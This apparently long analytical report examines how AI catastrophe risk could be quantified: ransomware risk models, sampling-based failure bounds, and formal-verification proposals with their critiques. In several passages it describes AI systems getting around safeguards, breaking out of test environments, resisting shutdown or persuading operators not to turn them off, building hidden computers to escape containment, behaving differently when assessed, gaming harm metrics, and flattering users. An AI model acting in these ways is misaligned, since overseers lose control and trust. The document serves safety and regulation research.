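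No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases, as a drug company can with its patients. One approach is to break a disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities, as reactor engineers do. Another is to test a system on a random sample of inputs and calculate how high its failure rate could be.

### Adapting the reactor method

Reactor analysts calculate risk by combining the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method doesn't carry over to AI because a neural network has no separate parts whose failures can be counted. Unlike a valve, an AI system can also create new accident sequences, since it may pursue a goal by getting around safeguards in ways its designers hadn't considered. The paper compares the analyst's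 task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

An event tree includes only the accidents its makers thought of, which is a weakness for reactors and a much bigger one for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into searching for hazards. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also distinguish harm caused by incompetence, such as an agent deleting files by mistake, from harm done competently, such as an agent carrying out a dangerous plan well. The second kind is harder to find because most tests look for failures to do the task.

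Assessors then trace each hazard to its consequences. They rate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as bands a factor of ten wide, rather than assigning exact probabilities. A workbook combines the ratings into a report card and records the assumptions behind them.

When data are scarce, giving a risk as a band is more honest than giving an exact figure, but somebody still has to choose the band. If there is nothing to count, that choice rests on expert judgement, just as an exact figure would. Bands also don't make it easier to meet a very strict limit, because placing a risk in the band below one in 100 million takes about as much evidence as giving an exact figure. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer broad coverage to precision, or "a mediocre answer to the right question". That seems a sensible way to decide which dangers to study first, but it can't show that a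 system meets a numerical limit.

### A ransomware model, step by step

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, modelled fewer dangers in more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states have help from AI. Cyberattacks suit risk modelling because they happen every day and leave at least a partial record.

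Each model calculates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

The model that Murray and colleagues studied most closely covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The attackers break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal the victim's files, encrypt the originals, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the stolen copies private. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hacking techniques under 14 goals, such as getting in or moving from one computer to the next. An attack succeeds only if every step does. Experts estimated each step's probability assuming that the previous step had succeeded, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent.

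The following figures are illustrative and don't come from SaferAI's model. Suppose that 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year. An attempt has four steps, which succeed 20%, 60%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a successful attack does $250,000 of damage. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.048

and the expected damage is

200 × 50 × 0.048 × $250,000 = $120 million per year

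Now suppose that AI makes the work easier. There are 300 groups making 75 attempts each, and the first three steps succeed 30%, 70% and 60% of the time. The chance of success rises to 0.1008, and the expected damage becomes

300 × 75 × 0.1008 × $250,000 = $567 million per year

No input grew by more than half, but the damage is nearly five times as large. A developer that looked at each change separately could have dismissed them all as modest. This is a good reason to build such models even when the inputs are rough.

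### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| The AI's hacking ability | Measured on two benchmarks |
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Incident data where available, otherwise judgement |
| The same four factors with AI | Judgement of human or simulated experts |
| Which steps an attack needs | The modellers' choice |

The AI's ability is the only input that comes straight from a test. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The best scores they used, from 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

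Figures for attacks without AI came from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and one specialist reviewed each model. Much of the information the modellers wanted isn't public. Criminals don't publish failed attempts, victims often keep quiet, and data on the chance of success at each step are rare.

Converting a benchmark score into a number of real attacks takes judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists about the ransomware model, and nine agreed to take part. The specialists were asked to imagine attackers with an AI able to solve a particular benchmark task and everything easier, and then to estimate the model's inputs. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, a full set was 50 estimates per person, although the team skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology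 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes experts giving a best guess and a range for each estimate, a practice with precedents in the nuclear industry. The specialists discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. A computer drew values at random from the final ranges to produce a spread of results, as in a reactor assessment.

This took too much expert time to repeat for the other eight models, so Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to play five different cybersecurity experts. A human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score also represented the best current ability, so the model was in effect estimating how much its own skills would help criminals. Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates are circular and may become more biased as AI systems get better at recognising when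 somebody is assessing them.

### How far the estimates spread

Both the human and the simulated experts estimated values for the ransomware model. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were sometimes 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors together, the gaps compound, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk differed in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

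The human experts' results were also very lopsided. More than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the average, so a minority of very bad outcomes largely determined the headline figure. Some individual answers were also odd. One specialist gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Uncertainty grows quickly in the worked example. Suppose the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage could each be three times higher or lower than assumed. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total usually stays within a factor of about seven of the original estimate, or between $85 million and $3.8 billion. If they all go in the same direction, the total could be as low as $21 million or as high as $15 billion.

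Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an analyst who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. Modelling every such connection quickly becomes impractical, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by taking all the inputs for each simulated outcome from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's.

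Seven of the nine models showed more risk with current AI than without it. The other two, which covered spying by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, showed less. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the apparent fall in risk to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for the figures without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even if the best guess stays the same.

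The models also omit factors that would lower the risk, such as new defences and the safeguards that stop an AI system from helping criminals. They omit entirely new kinds of attack too, which would raise it. Jackson and colleagues argue that no team can model every scenario, so a total added up from the modelled ones tends to be a lower bound on the risk, whereas a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

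### Bounding a failure rate by sampling

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed testing the AI system directly instead of relying on expert guesses about attackers. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests whether the system stays below that probability within that range. This improves on an ordinary safety report because the authority must state publicly how much failure it accepts before anyone sees the results, and an outsider can repeat the test without access to the system's internals.

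The testing tool, RoMA, starts from one input the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many random changes within the permitted range and records, for each altered photograph, the highest score the network gives any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and rescales them if they don't. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many photographs in the same category and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average.

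The resulting figure bounds the chance that a random disturbance of the chosen kind will make the network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly. The test starts only with correctly classified photographs, so it doesn't count pedestrians that the network misses even in perfect conditions.

For very rare failures, RoMA's figure is a modelled estimate rather than a count, because it assumes that the scores still follow a bell curve beyond the range of the data. Among 1,000 altered photographs, the highest score typically lies about three standard deviations above the average, whereas a failure with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations above it, where there are no data.

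The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from earlier experiments. On the small ACAS Xu networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft, researchers could calculate the exact answer. RoMA came within 1% of it and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test of language models with random typing errors, RoMA's estimates were 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The scores in that test often failed the check for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. These results support using RoMA to measure robustness to within about a percentage point. They don't show that it works for very rare failures, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

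Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, with a target of one failure in a billion hours. They describe how the test would work but report no measured failure rate, and they leave a trial on a real system for future work. The example also mixes units, because the test gives a failure rate per altered image while the target is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour.

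Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a target of one in a billion would need at 99% confidence. Even if the test found no failures, the margin of error alone would have to be below one in a billion, so the number is

n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

At a billion images per second, the test would take 73 years. It needs so many images because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for failures being rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. The bound for a run without any failures needs far fewer images, about 4.6 billion.

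The certificate stops being valid when conditions move outside the permitted range, such as in weather the authority didn't include. Levy and Perl suggest fitting a monitor that detects this and switches the car to a safe manoeuvre. A major update also requires a new test.

RoMA measures how often random disturbances cause failures, so its results don't cover an attacker who searches for a disturbance that causes one. Even without an attacker, random sampling can miss a small region of dangerous inputs and make the system look safer than it is.

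Sampling is much more useful for common failures. Levy and Perl cite earlier work in which small changes to the format of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A few hundred well-chosen requests are enough to measure a failure that frequent, and a regulator could set a limit on it now.

### Three hundred million system-years

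Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that an AI system would escape human control less than once in 100 million years of operation, following Russell's figure. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take 300 million independent system-years (one system running for one year) without a failure.

A million copies of an AI system may provide little more evidence than one because they share the same flaws, even though they would accumulate 300 million years of combined operation in 300 years, and 300 million copies would do so in one year. Developers also replace their models long before 300 years have passed, which restarts the count. A year without an escape is also weak evidence if the system had no ability or opportunity to escape.

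Running more copies also makes the target harder to meet, because Russell's limit was for humanity as a whole, not for each copy. If a million systems each had a one in 100 million chance per year of causing a loss of control, and did so independently, the total risk would be about 1% per year. To bring the total down to one in 100 million, each system would have to stay below one in 100 trillion, and demonstrating this would take 300 trillion system-years. A million systems would need 300 million years to accumulate them, and any other number of copies would need just as long.

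Reactor operators and airlines can learn from accidents because the rest of the world survives them. An irreversible loss of control over AI would refute a low risk estimate, but too late for anyone to use the lesson. Until then, the record will contain no such events, whatever the true risk is. Ten years without a loss of control would be 90% likely if the risk were 1% a year, and practically certain if it were one in 100 million a year. Such a record would therefore raise the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one by a factor of only 1.1.

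Jackson and colleagues describe the same difficulty for risk models in general. Analysts normally validate a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods, but a catastrophe model is meant to prevent the events that would validate it. Analysts can still partly check such a model by testing its parts separately, varying its inputs to see which ones matter, and comparing it with models that other teams built on different assumptions.

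Near misses could also help, though developers have documented few of them well. Suppose that AI agents break out of a test environment once a year, and that the remaining defences fail to contain one breakout in 100. The risk of losing control is then 1% per year. To reduce that risk to one in 100 million per year, the remaining defences would have to fail only once in 100 million breakouts. Counting breakouts gives a solid estimate of how often they happen, and could quickly show that a developer was wrong to assume they were rare. It provides much less evidence about how often the remaining defences fail.

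Testing before release can't currently fill this gap. Researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They broadly agreed that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly a system could behave, and that established methods can't give high-confidence assurances about the worst case. One of their examples was from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests missed how readily a version of GPT-4o flattered users and went along with unhealthy behaviour. They wanted research on quantitative guarantees like those for jet engines and reactors, but didn't think current techniques could provide strong ones for frontier AI.

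### Thresholds that inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable but still want companies to start setting numerical limits on risk. Developers already use two cruder kinds of threshold. One is the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so it serves mainly to identify models that need closer scrutiny. The other is a capability, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might prohibit releasing a model that would raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a stated amount.

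Under their proposal, a company chooses a risk threshold, uses a risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would cross it, and then tests its AI systems for that capability. In the ransomware example, the company would convert a damage limit of $300 million a year into the benchmark score at which expected damage reaches that amount. It could then check the score before each release without estimating the damage again.

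Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a risk threshold. It ties a company's decisions to harm, which is what society cares about, rather than to test scores. It helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for executives to persuade themselves that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. Finally, a threshold doesn't commit anyone to a particular safety measure that may soon be out of date.

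They also list the arguments against. The estimates are poor, and a limit on harm ignores AI's many beneficial uses. Setting a limit requires difficult value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on precautions and what to do about uncertainty. A threshold may also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. This objection seems especially serious when developers write their own risk models. A company facing $567 million of expected damage and a limit of $300 million could comply on paper by halving the assumed number of criminal groups, and the public data are too poor to prove it wrong.

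Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to treat the risk figure as one consideration in setting them. They think regulators are the most legitimate choice to eventually set the risk thresholds.

Converting a risk limit into a capability threshold does not remove the error in the risk model. If two groups of experts give damage estimates that differ tenfold, they will also disagree about which benchmark score is too high. The conversion does let them have that argument before there is a finished product with a launch date, and it lets outsiders take part.

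Analysts could test whether the estimates are improving by predicting next year's ransomware losses and comparing the prediction with what happens. The comparison would be rough, since reports of losses vary widely and it is often unclear whether the attackers used AI. Accurate ransomware predictions would also be little evidence that forecasts of losing control of an AI system are reliable, because there are no yearly losses to check those forecasts against.

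### Rough numbers and false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing uncertain figures lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people may both say that AI "significantly" increases the risk of cyberattacks and might never notice that one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold increase. Because the inputs to their own espionage model were explicit, the team could also trace part of a suspicious result to the narrow ranges.

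Critics object that a detailed calculation can look like knowledge when it is mostly guesswork. Several participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that complex models were worth building with the data now available. Each extra step requires another estimate, so a model with fourteen steps can easily be less reliable than one with four. People also drop the caveats when they repeat the resulting figures.

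Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different risk totals and still agree on which precaution would help most. In the ransomware example, halving the chance of a break-in halves the estimated damage, whether the total is $85 million or $3.8 billion. A rough model can therefore help a defender choose between precautions. But a developer who wants to show that a system is below a risk limit needs the total itself, and a total that omits an unknown number of scenarios can make a dangerous system look acceptable.

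## Formal proof as a safety requirement for AI

A calculated risk figure leaves out scenarios that its makers failed to imagine, and a clean test record is weak evidence about rare failures. Some researchers therefore want developers of the most capable AI systems to prove mathematically that people can control them. The nuclear, aviation and drug industries don't have to do anything like this, so the demand for proof needs a justification beyond these precedents. Reactor operators analyse a list of assumed accidents but don't have to prove that the core can't melt. Aircraft manufacturers may use formal proof in place of some software reviews and tests, but they don't have to. Drug companies rely on statistics about patient outcomes.

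### The argument for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that an AI system, however intelligent, can't prove something false or do something that is provably impossible. So if a proof establishes that a system can't break a rule, the rule holds even against an adversary much cleverer than the people who wrote it.

In Tegmark's plan, an AI system would search for these proofs. The search can be enormous because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Checking a proof is easier, since it only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Similarly, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve. Because the proofs can be checked this way, the plan doesn't require anyone to trust the AI system that finds them.

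Under the plan, an AI system first learns how to do a task. People then write a specification with AI's help, and AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer chips run only programs that come with a valid proof.

The first step usually produces a neural network, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to prove much about. They argue that networks learn better than ordinary code because training can adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and a Python program can't be adjusted this way. But once a network has learned a good method, ordinary code should be able to carry it out just as efficiently. They would have a second AI system work out the network's method and rewrite it as code that a computer can verify. They expect that powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks.

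The argument is weakest where it assumes that the network has learned a method short enough to write down. A network that recognises sarcasm may rely on millions of small regularities, and code that reproduced them all might be no easier to verify than the network. Tegmark has suggested that most of the weights in a large language model store facts, leaving only a small part that needs a proof. But some dangers, such as instructions for making a virus, come from the stored facts themselves.

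Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a superintelligent system. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a clever adversary may find it. The logic is sound, but it shows only that a safe system has a proof of its safety, and that proof may be too long for any computer to discover. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which an adversary could manipulate, but this is a reason to want a proof and doesn't make one easier to find.

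They compare their policy to drug approval, in which a company has to "prove" to the FDA's experts that a drug meets safety standards. In this process, proof means persuading the experts with trial results, whereas Tegmark said in his 2023 talk that he did not mean proof "in the weak sense of persuading some judge".

### What the addition example proved

Tegmark's main demonstration that the plan can work is a small network that learned to add binary numbers. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) explains how Tegmark and his colleagues turned the network into a program.

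The network read two numbers one pair of digits at a time and kept a short list of values in memory between steps. Once it got every test sum right, the researchers recorded its memory about 10,000 times and found that the values fell into four tight clusters. These matched the four possible combinations of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Software then searched for the simplest formulas that reproduced the changes from one step to the next, and wrote them out in Python. The resulting program applies the addition method children learn at school to binary digits. It looks at the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if one or all three of them are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are.

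Finally, the researchers used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools, to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, including ones nobody had tested. They did this step by hand. The specification was not in dispute, because mathematicians already agree on what addition is.

The proof is about the program, and the evidence that the network follows the same method still comes from tests. This doesn't matter if people run the program and discard the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, but if the network stays in use, a regulator still has no formal guarantee about it.

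The method extracted a correct program for 32 of 62 simple tasks, all of which a network had already learned perfectly. It failed at addition in bases 3 to 7 and at finding the largest number seen so far in a list. None of the networks needed to keep more than 81 values in memory. These results show that people can sometimes turn learned behaviour into verified code, but frontier models are a huge step beyond these networks, and most of what they do has no agreed definition, as addition does.

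### A guarantee in three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a broader framework. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and Bengio. A guarantee in their sense has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
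- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate or a probability bound that others can check.

Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, because the verifier can examine each output before it takes effect.

In an invented example, an AI system controls the pump that fills a 1,000-litre water tank. The specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the tank starts half full and only the pump fills it, adding at most 20 litres a minute. The level sensor is accurate to within 10 litres, and the pump may keep running for up to two minutes after a stop command. A small gatekeeper program reads the sensor every minute. If the reading is above 900 litres, it sends the pump a stop command and overrides any command from the AI system.

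The verifier checks the worst case. At the last reading before the stop order, the sensor shows at most 900 litres, so the tank holds at most 910. A minute later, when the gatekeeper gives the order, the tank holds at most 930. The pump can add another 40 before it stops, bringing the total to at most 970. So the tank cannot overflow in the model, however clever or hostile the AI system is.

Real pumps sometimes jam. Suppose a pump ignores one stop order in a million, and the gatekeeper gives at most 100 orders a day. The chance of an overflow on any given day is then at most

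100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow the guarantee to be a bound on the probability of failure. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British research programme based on these ideas, objected when a critic described the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. But such a bound is still an estimate from a model, like a reactor's core-damage frequency, except that the reasoning has been proved correct. A figure such as one in a million still has to be based on observed failures, such as counts of jammed pumps.

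The model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose each minute carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of something the model leaves out, such as a neighbour filling the tank with a hose. Over a day, or 1,440 minutes, the guarantee against overflow in the original model, where pumps never jam, holds with a probability of at least 98.6%. Over a year, that lower bound falls to 0.5%, which is too low to be useful.

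Under the same rule, meeting Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year would require the chance of such a surprise to be below about two in 100 trillion per minute. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take 300 million years without a surprise, as long as confirming the limit without a proof. The proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed about the world.

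Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators reduce the problem by verifying a system for a short period and then renewing the guarantee, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trusted backup that can take over. These measures suit a water tank or a car, which a backup can bring to a safe state. They help much less if the system's first unforeseen action is irreversible.

### No specification of harm

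Even the tank's specification is incomplete, because a gatekeeper that never let the pump run would satisfy it while leaving the people who depend on the tank without water.

In an interview in January 2026, Russell explained why a general AI system is much harder to specify than an aircraft. He said an aircraft should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to, whereas a general AI system has countless uses and so can do harm in too many ways for anyone to write down. Aircraft engineers need far more than Russell's one sentence, but they can list an airliner's functions and ask what happens if each one fails, which nobody can do for a system that attempts whatever people ask of it.

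Russell instead proposed red lines, a few things that AI must never do. His examples were copying itself without permission, pretending to be human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Most people would agree with all three, but verifying that a system obeys them requires precise definitions. Unauthorised copying is the easiest to define, because computers can check where a program's files go. Whether an answer helps a terrorist is harder to define, because it depends on who is asking and what they already know, and the same answer might be used to teach biology.

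Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this difficulty. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, they would need a detailed model of what happens after people follow its advice. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may fail once a capable system starts minimising it. For example, if a company measured harm by counting complaints, the system might make it harder to complain.

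Harm to other people's systems is hard to specify even when all the systems are software. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program meets its own specification. Proving that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database is harder, because the specification would have to describe a bug that nobody has found yet.

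### No adequate model of people or biology

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) concentrates on the world model. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals need "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

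One reader objected that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the idea, since the same paper also suggests DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The paper does contain both versions, and this narrower one is much easier to achieve. A machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the human body, and a proof that it always makes the comparison looks achievable. Such a machine would block an order for smallpox but would not recognise a new virus designed by AI, which is one of the dangers that made people want the guarantee.

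Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to avoid predicting human behaviour. The model specifies a set of actions a person might take, and the verifier must show that the system is safe whichever one the person chooses. This works for the water tank, where a user may open the tap at any time. For a chatbot, the set would have to include believing a false answer and using a true one to poison somebody, so hardly any answer would pass. Justifying a smaller set would require a theory of what people will and won't do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, asked how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology, particularly for AI systems able to exploit it.

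Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general replies. First, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over a developer's unexplained assurance. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so accurate enough models of the world must be possible. That doesn't follow, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may not be good enough for a verifier to exclude every harmful plan.

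Omohundro, answering Dickson, added that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter replied that physicists who had never seen water freeze could not work out from those laws how it freezes under pressure. A verifier that can't calculate the consequences of the laws gains little from knowing them.

Dickson also uses the Perseverance rover to show how little of a physical system a software proof may cover. Before the rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that software bugs would not make the lander fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Somebody also has to confirm that the machine on the launch pad matches the one in the proof,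 with no faulty parts or hidden changes, and users can't do this for a chatbot on a distant server.

### Proving less

Omohundro's best reply is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever software already exists. He would start with the infrastructure that an AI system might attack, by building software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and chips that limit how much computing an AI system can use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can access without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop after a fixed time.

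These properties are much easier to specify than harm, and engineers have already proved similar ones. The operating system kernel seL4, for example, has a proof that its code meets its specification. In a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a piloted helicopter. Dalrymple and colleagues note, however, that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the chips.

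A regulator could ask for a proof that pressing an off switch always cuts the power. The Future of Life Institute's requirement that the system never resist being turned off is broader, because it would also rule out persuading the operator not to press the switch. Proofs about containment are limited in a similar way. A commenter told Omohundro that a hostile AI system could secretly build its own computers outside any verified infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge" and had no complete answer for the years before verified hardware is everywhere. Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He expects people to keep building general AI systems because narrower verified tools can't compete with them.

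### What computer-checked mathematics changes

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI couldn't yet find proofs as well as their plan required, but hoped that it soon would. Later results supported that hope. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026 AI systems were finding much longer proofs of research results in the same way. Nobody has to read every line of such a proof to trust it, as expected from the argument about checking and finding.

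AI could make verified software far cheaper. The original proof of seL4, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, and few companies would pay for it. If AI can do most of the proof work, cost will no longer be a good reason to leave critical software unverified.

In mathematics, though, people rarely disagree about the specification. The meaning of the Olympiad problems was already clear, and experts translated them into Lean before AlphaProof started work. The problems also don't involve the physical world, so the proofs didn't depend on a world model that could be wrong. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proving, but objected that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. AI's progress at finding proofs doesn't answer most of that objection.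 AI can help with the earlier work too, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, but people still have to decide which answer they want. A mistake in the specification may even become more dangerous, since a system that is good at finding proofs is also good at finding programs that satisfy the specification's wording but not its purpose.

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments that powerful AI should act on the world only through verified gatekeepers. In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first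 AI* (2025), nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for particular applications.

ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions, so part of the money goes to helping people examine those.

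The programme has turned mainly to cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, though existing projects will finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million will go to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from code on millions of Android phones to systems that contain AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

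## Where the three precedents fit AI and where they do not

Requiring AI to meet the standards for reactors, airliners and medicines would mean requiring three different things, because regulators in each field examine different objects and accept different evidence.

| | Reactors | Airliner systems | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator assesses | A plant design and its site | An aircraft type | A drug for stated uses and doses |
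| Harm | Core damage and escaping radiation | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Side effects, weighed against benefits |
| Unit of exposure | Reactor-year | Flight hour | Patient, or person-year |
| Main evidence | Process assurance and analysis of assumed accidents, supported by modelled estimates | Modelled estimates and process assurance | Statistical evidence from randomised trials |
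| Who has to make the case | The company applying for the licence | The manufacturer | The drug company |
| After approval | Resident inspectors, event reports, ordered upgrades | Defect reports, compulsory repairs, grounding | Side-effect reports, new warnings, withdrawal |

In all three industries, the company has to provide evidence that its product is acceptably safe, and the regulator can still act after approval. The kind of evidence depends on the product. A drug company can count outcomes because each patient is a separate trial of the same molecule. An aircraft manufacturer can multiply failure probabilities because engineers know the parts and have some reason to think they fail separately. A regulator would learn much less from these methods about a frontier AI model that lacks the properties they depend on.

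### A fixed design and a bounded use

An approved drug contains the same molecule that was tested in its trials, and an airline can't alter a certified aircraft without approval. A released AI model also seems to have a fixed design, because its weights are a file that can be copied exactly, whereas manufactured tablets always vary slightly.

But the weights are only part of what people use. Developers keep changing the instructions a model receives, the tools it can operate and the filters around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A regulator could go further and approve the model together with its tools and filters, so that changing any of them required permission.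 A developer who discovered a dangerous flaw would then need permission to fix it. The FAA eases this problem by giving minor design changes a simpler approval process, but nobody has worked out which changes to an AI system are minor.

Limits on use are harder to set. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) contrasts AI with the discrete products that the FDA approves, which have an identifiable chemical composition and a mechanism that scientists can test. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, overstates the point about mechanisms, since the FDA also approves drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. A stronger contrast is that a drug's label names particular patients and doses, while a frontier model has no such label. Doctors may prescribe a drug for something else, but the trials tested it for one use. One customer may ask a frontier model to draft a lease and another to analyse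 a virus, and a good record with leases is little evidence of how the model will behave when analysing a virus.

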